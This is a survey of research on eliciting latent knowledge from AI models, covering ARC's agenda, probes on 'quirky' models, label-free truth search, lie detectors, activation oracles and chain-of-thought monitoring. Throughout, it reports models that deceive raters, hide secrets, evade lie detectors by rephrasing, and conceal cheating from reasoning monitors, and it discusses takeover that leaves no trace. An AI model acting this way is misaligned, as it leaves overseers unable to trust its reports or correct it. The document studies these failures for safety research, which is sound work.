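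David Matolcsi, who worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left sceptical and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One of his objections, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, is that harmless events can also be new. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the vault's AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted episodes, and it is hard to see how a detector could accept this while rejecting a new kind of tampering. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. His colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, but nobody could settle the disagreement because ARC had no working algorithm. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found no detector that worked across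 all the models and tasks they tried.

ARC responded to the nanobot problem by arguing that tampering is fragile. If developers delete half the actions from a plan that fakes every camera, one camera may show the diamond while another shows that it is gone. With half of an honest plan deleted, the predicted footage may show an empty pedestal, but it will be consistent across cameras. Matolcsi liked the idea but pointed out that the robber may be tampering too. An honest AI that defends every camera would then appear to be tampering, because half of its plan would protect only half the cameras. ARC had no solution to this problem.

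He also asked which facts need an explanation. A language model has memorised that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and there is little more to explain. But if developers also accept "the model behaves well when asked" without explanation, they will miss a model that is only pretending. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher says that the plan has since become bolder and easier to test. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about data from the outside world. It would also prefer those facts to be simple, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

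*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the Alignment Research Center's newer agenda, describes the same ambition. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of by running it on sample inputs. The conjecture is that for any type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. The method may never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. To estimate how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, a sampler would test a thousand of them and assume the rest are similar. ARC's kind of estimator would start from a reason to expect about half, and adjust the total only for the numbers it had checked. ARC wants an alternative to sampling because a model that answers honestly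 whenever people can check, but not otherwise, would fool the sampler.

ARC has an estimator that beats sampling for a basic type of neural network with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator has to account for. An ARC researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind. Anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner". In 2025, an ARC researcher reported on ARC's website that conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest since 2022, but most of that progress was on estimation rather than reporters.

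Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The 50 per cent he gave in 2021 answered a different question, whether a solution exists at all, with no deadline. He regards the work as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20 to 30 per cent. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months.

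In replies to readers of *Returning to ARC*, ARC concedes that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. It also says developers might use a successful estimator to ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate would rise sharply if the model began trying to take over, but not if the model could do so without leaving anything for the investigators to find. ARC says that catching this would require asking about the causes of what people observe as well as the observations themselves, which is the original problem of the diamond and the camera.

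## The hopeful view: honest reporting may generalise in practice

ARC's counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it would. Christiano and colleagues describe two beliefs that people who are optimistic about alignment seem to hold. The first is that ELK will turn out to be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs, because reporters trained on questions people can answer will also answer harder ones honestly, or because some other practical method will work. On this view, the mismatched Bayes nets in ARC's counterexample will never really come up. The second is that ELK will be a problem only for superintelligent AIs, so developers could stop at weaker AIs, whose work people can check piece by piece, and have them help solve it. ARC had not spoken to anyone who both expected ELK to be a real problem and was content never to fix it.

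The strongest argument for the first belief is that a model learns the relevant concepts before anyone gives it labels. A predictor that forecasts a theft already represents the diamond as gone, so the labels only have to teach the reporter which of the predictor's existing concepts the question is about. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. They conjecture that a language model with a strong prior concept of the right behaviour may learn to follow that concept instead of fitting the raters' errors, because fitting the errors would require a more complicated function.

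However, a language model was also trained on much text about what people believe, so it may have learned the concept "what a person would say" just as well as "what is true". To find out which one a reporter has learned, researchers have to test it on cases where the two differ, without having trained it on the truth in such cases. Scoring its answers still requires knowing the truth, so experimenters use questions with known answers and hide some of those answers from the raters or the reporter.

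### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

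The researchers used probes as reporters. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one layer. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. In the training examples, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either.

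The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.75

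When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89 per cent of the gap. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Results also varied by subject, and on one set of science questions the method that did best overall recovered only 40 per cent of the gap.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent the truth while outputting something else, and that a probe trained on easy examples can find it. But they don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because the probe was trained on labels from Alice, who is never wrong. A probe that tracked what Alice would say would do just as well on Bob's hard questions as one that tracked the truth.

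### Searching for truth without labels

If researchers could find the truth in a model's activations without using labels, rater errors would not matter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Suppose a probe gives a statement the probability *p*₊ and its negation the probability *p*₋. The method looks for the probe that makes the average of

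(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

as small as possible over many such pairs. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe for falsehood can pass this test as well as a probe for truth, so researchers still need a few labels to tell which they have found.

Features other than truth can also pass the consistency test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites an argument by Farquhar and colleagues that methods of this kind often fail to find knowledge because a model has many other prominent features. For example, if a character in the text has firm opinions, they disbelieve the negation of any statement they believe, so a probe for their opinions has a loss of zero. The same is true of a probe for the opinions of a consistent human rater. The test therefore can't distinguish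 the two reporters, and any preference for the truth has to come from something other than the test.

Mallen and colleagues found some preference of this kind in their own models. Probes from Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no labels, rarely followed the model's output when it was wrong. But they recovered only 54 per cent of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, and 15 per cent when fitted to all the questions. A method without labels is attractive mainly because it can use questions nobody can answer, but including such questions here made the probes worse.

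*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports better results with a different approach. A pretrained model labels its own training examples, and the researchers fine-tune it on a set of those labels that fit together well. This matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks, and it also worked for training a general-purpose assistant. The model wasn't trained on the human labels, so it can't have learned its answers from their mistakes. It could still have picked up widespread misconceptions from its pretraining text, since these also fit together well. The experiment shows that human labels may be unnecessary for some questions with known answers, but it doesn't show that the model would report a fact that people would deny.

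### Training on labels that are wrong

Other researchers have trained models on labels that contain errors, which is closer to Yudkowsky's concern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on answers from weaker ones. According to Harris and colleagues, the strong models avoided some of their teachers' errors, but not all. They answered more accurately if the researchers first trained them on unlabelled material related to the task, which supports the view that a model learns a familiar concept more easily than a teacher's misunderstanding of it.

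This experiment does separate copying the labeller from tracking the truth, and the student did some of each. But the test may be too easy, because a language model's training gives it little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, while its training data contains many examples of how people do.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The training made the model's answers more convincing to people with limited time to check them, but no more often correct. This happened on ordinary question-answering and programming tasks, although no one trained the model to deceive. However, the experiment rewarded answers in the very cases where people were likely to be fooled, so it doesn't show what a reporter trained only on easy cases would do.

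A more recent idea is to tell the model how its raters err. Harris and colleagues gave a language model one-digit addition problems, each with an answer proposed by a user, and asked whether the answer was right. The reward depended on a number *s*, which represents how easily the evaluator is swayed by agreement:

| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is right | the larger of 1 and *s* | *s* |
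| Model says it is wrong | 0 | 1 |

In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If it is spread evenly over that range, its average is 1, so a model that doesn't know *s* gets the same average reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer as for correcting it. The researchers told one group of models the value of *s* for each problem, then tested them with a value they had never seen in training, which meant that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all.

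The rate of wrong agreement was 21.6 per cent for these models, compared with 47.9 per cent for models without labels and 47.6 per cent for models with shuffled labels. The 21.6 per cent is an average over nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. Six of them learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three remained as sycophantic as before.

This is a rare experiment in which training rewards a false answer and the researchers then test whether the model will give the true one. Its success depends on knowing what the error is. A developer who doesn't know that a perfect picture can fool the camera couldn't write the corresponding label. The models had also seen honest answers rewarded, because true answers received a higher reward whenever *s* was below 1.

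The same paper's other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for an unbiased one. Responses were even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent when the training articles had no labels. For the original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, the figure was 82.0 per cent.

### Secrets and lies

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but the researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

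Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three families of models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for instance, writes replies suited to a female user but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The most effective techniques were based on prefilling, in which the questioner writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A few words can be enough to extract a secret, which is encouraging for the view that honest answers are easy to elicit. It may also mean that these models hide their secrets poorly, because a short period of fine-tuning changed what they say without changing much else.

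Researchers can avoid planting secrets by using models that already have them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests models that give untruthful answers because of censorship. Asking the same model whether its answer was deceptive was a strong way to detect lies. Fine-tuning for general honesty improved detection slightly for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and not at all for Qwen3-32B. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out, on the theory that a model has better access to its own internal states than an outside reader.

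Lie detectors have a weakness that affects all these experiments. If fine-tuning a model to state a falsehood also makes the model believe it, the model has no hidden knowledge to detect, and a detector that reports no lie is right. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises this concern about the models researchers commonly use to test detectors. It also reports an error in the published code for one well-known detector. The original study found that the detector caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. With the error corrected, it caught 73.2 per cent.

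Developers might also use a lie detector to train a model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector in the study caught between 35 and 99.8 per cent of deceptive answers, depending on how many false alarms the researchers accepted (up to 25 per cent). But it relied partly on the wording of the answers, so a model could evade it by rephrasing a lie.

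In all of this work, as in ARC's problem, the model's output is false and its internal state contains the truth. But ARC's problem also involves facts that no rater could have noticed, whereas the experimenters here know the truth and in most cases put it there. A human simulator is honest about everything people know, so it would pass these tests and fail only on facts that raters could not have noticed.

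### Models that read other models

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something very similar to the reporter that ARC proposed. They trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. The training used questions with known answers, and the oracles were then applied to kinds of fine-tuned models that were not in the training data. The oracles could report information that was in the activations but not in the text the model was reading. The baseline strategy of training on easy cases therefore generalised at least to these new kinds of models.

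*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem in interpreting such results. An oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the text the other model was reading, then answer from that text alone. For the SmartVault, this would mean recovering the footage from the predictor's state and reasoning about it as a viewer would, which is what the human simulator does. A test can show that an oracle is doing more than this only if the text doesn't give away the answer. Questions about secrets fine-tuned into a model's weights meet this condition, so they provide better evidence than questions about the prompt.

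An oracle can also miss concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to express it, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to report tampering is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has no latent knowledge of it.

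A second method uses no human answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that this lets the descriptions mention things the researchers hadn't thought to ask about. The method closely resembles the most popular winning idea in ARC's prize contest. ARC objected that the two AIs in that idea could succeed by using a hidden code instead of true answers.

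The evidence so far fits part of this objection. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they also make false claims about the text the model was reading. These claims don't become less frequent with more training, so training for reconstruction doesn't by itself remove them. They could be a code, but they may just be guesses that don't harm the reconstruction.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the autoencoders' descriptions of a model's activations reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint has misled the model, or expose something it has silently made up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make it worse on some. They also reduced false claims and improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions in the text. The training objective doesn't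 include raters' opinions, so it doesn't directly reward simulating a rater. But people can confirm a description only when they have some other way to learn the truth, and the tests cover only such cases.

### What happens under training pressure

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. How well this reasoning reveals latent knowledge depends on the incentives that shape it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a Google model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of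 cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned cheating stayed about the same.

The result shows that a training signal can change what a model discloses faster than it changes what the model does. An honest reporter could become dishonest this way if its answers lowered the reward for a plan that would otherwise score well. The result doesn't show that a reporter would simulate its raters, because nobody was training a reporter here.

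Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence concerns character rather than factual reporting, and truthfulness might generalise more easily than a whole personality, but it counts against assuming that good behaviour learned on easy cases will spread by default. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning silently, developers will depend more on methods that read their internal state.

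### Letting weaker AIs solve it

If honest reporting doesn't generalise by itself, AIs that people can still supervise might find a method that makes it generalise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some direct evidence on AIs as alignment researchers. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods, and tested them in training runs of about half an hour. Their best methods reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

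The agents succeeded on problems where a public benchmark measures whether a method works. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, which has no such benchmark. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks of this kind, because the people who judge the work miss their mistakes. An AI might propose a reporter that seems honest on every question people can check, which would leave those people in the same position as the owner of the SmartVault.

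Research on weak supervision offers a partial way around this. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for effective ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Experimenters in such a study can know the right answers even when the weak teacher doesn't, so they can score each proposal. Agents could search in the same way for methods that recover the truth from models like those trained to answer wrongly for Bob. People would then have to trust that a method selected on such models also works on a predictor that knows things people don't. Christiano and colleagues argue that theoretical work helps, because knowing where each strategy could fail tells people what to measure before they delegate the problem to an AI.
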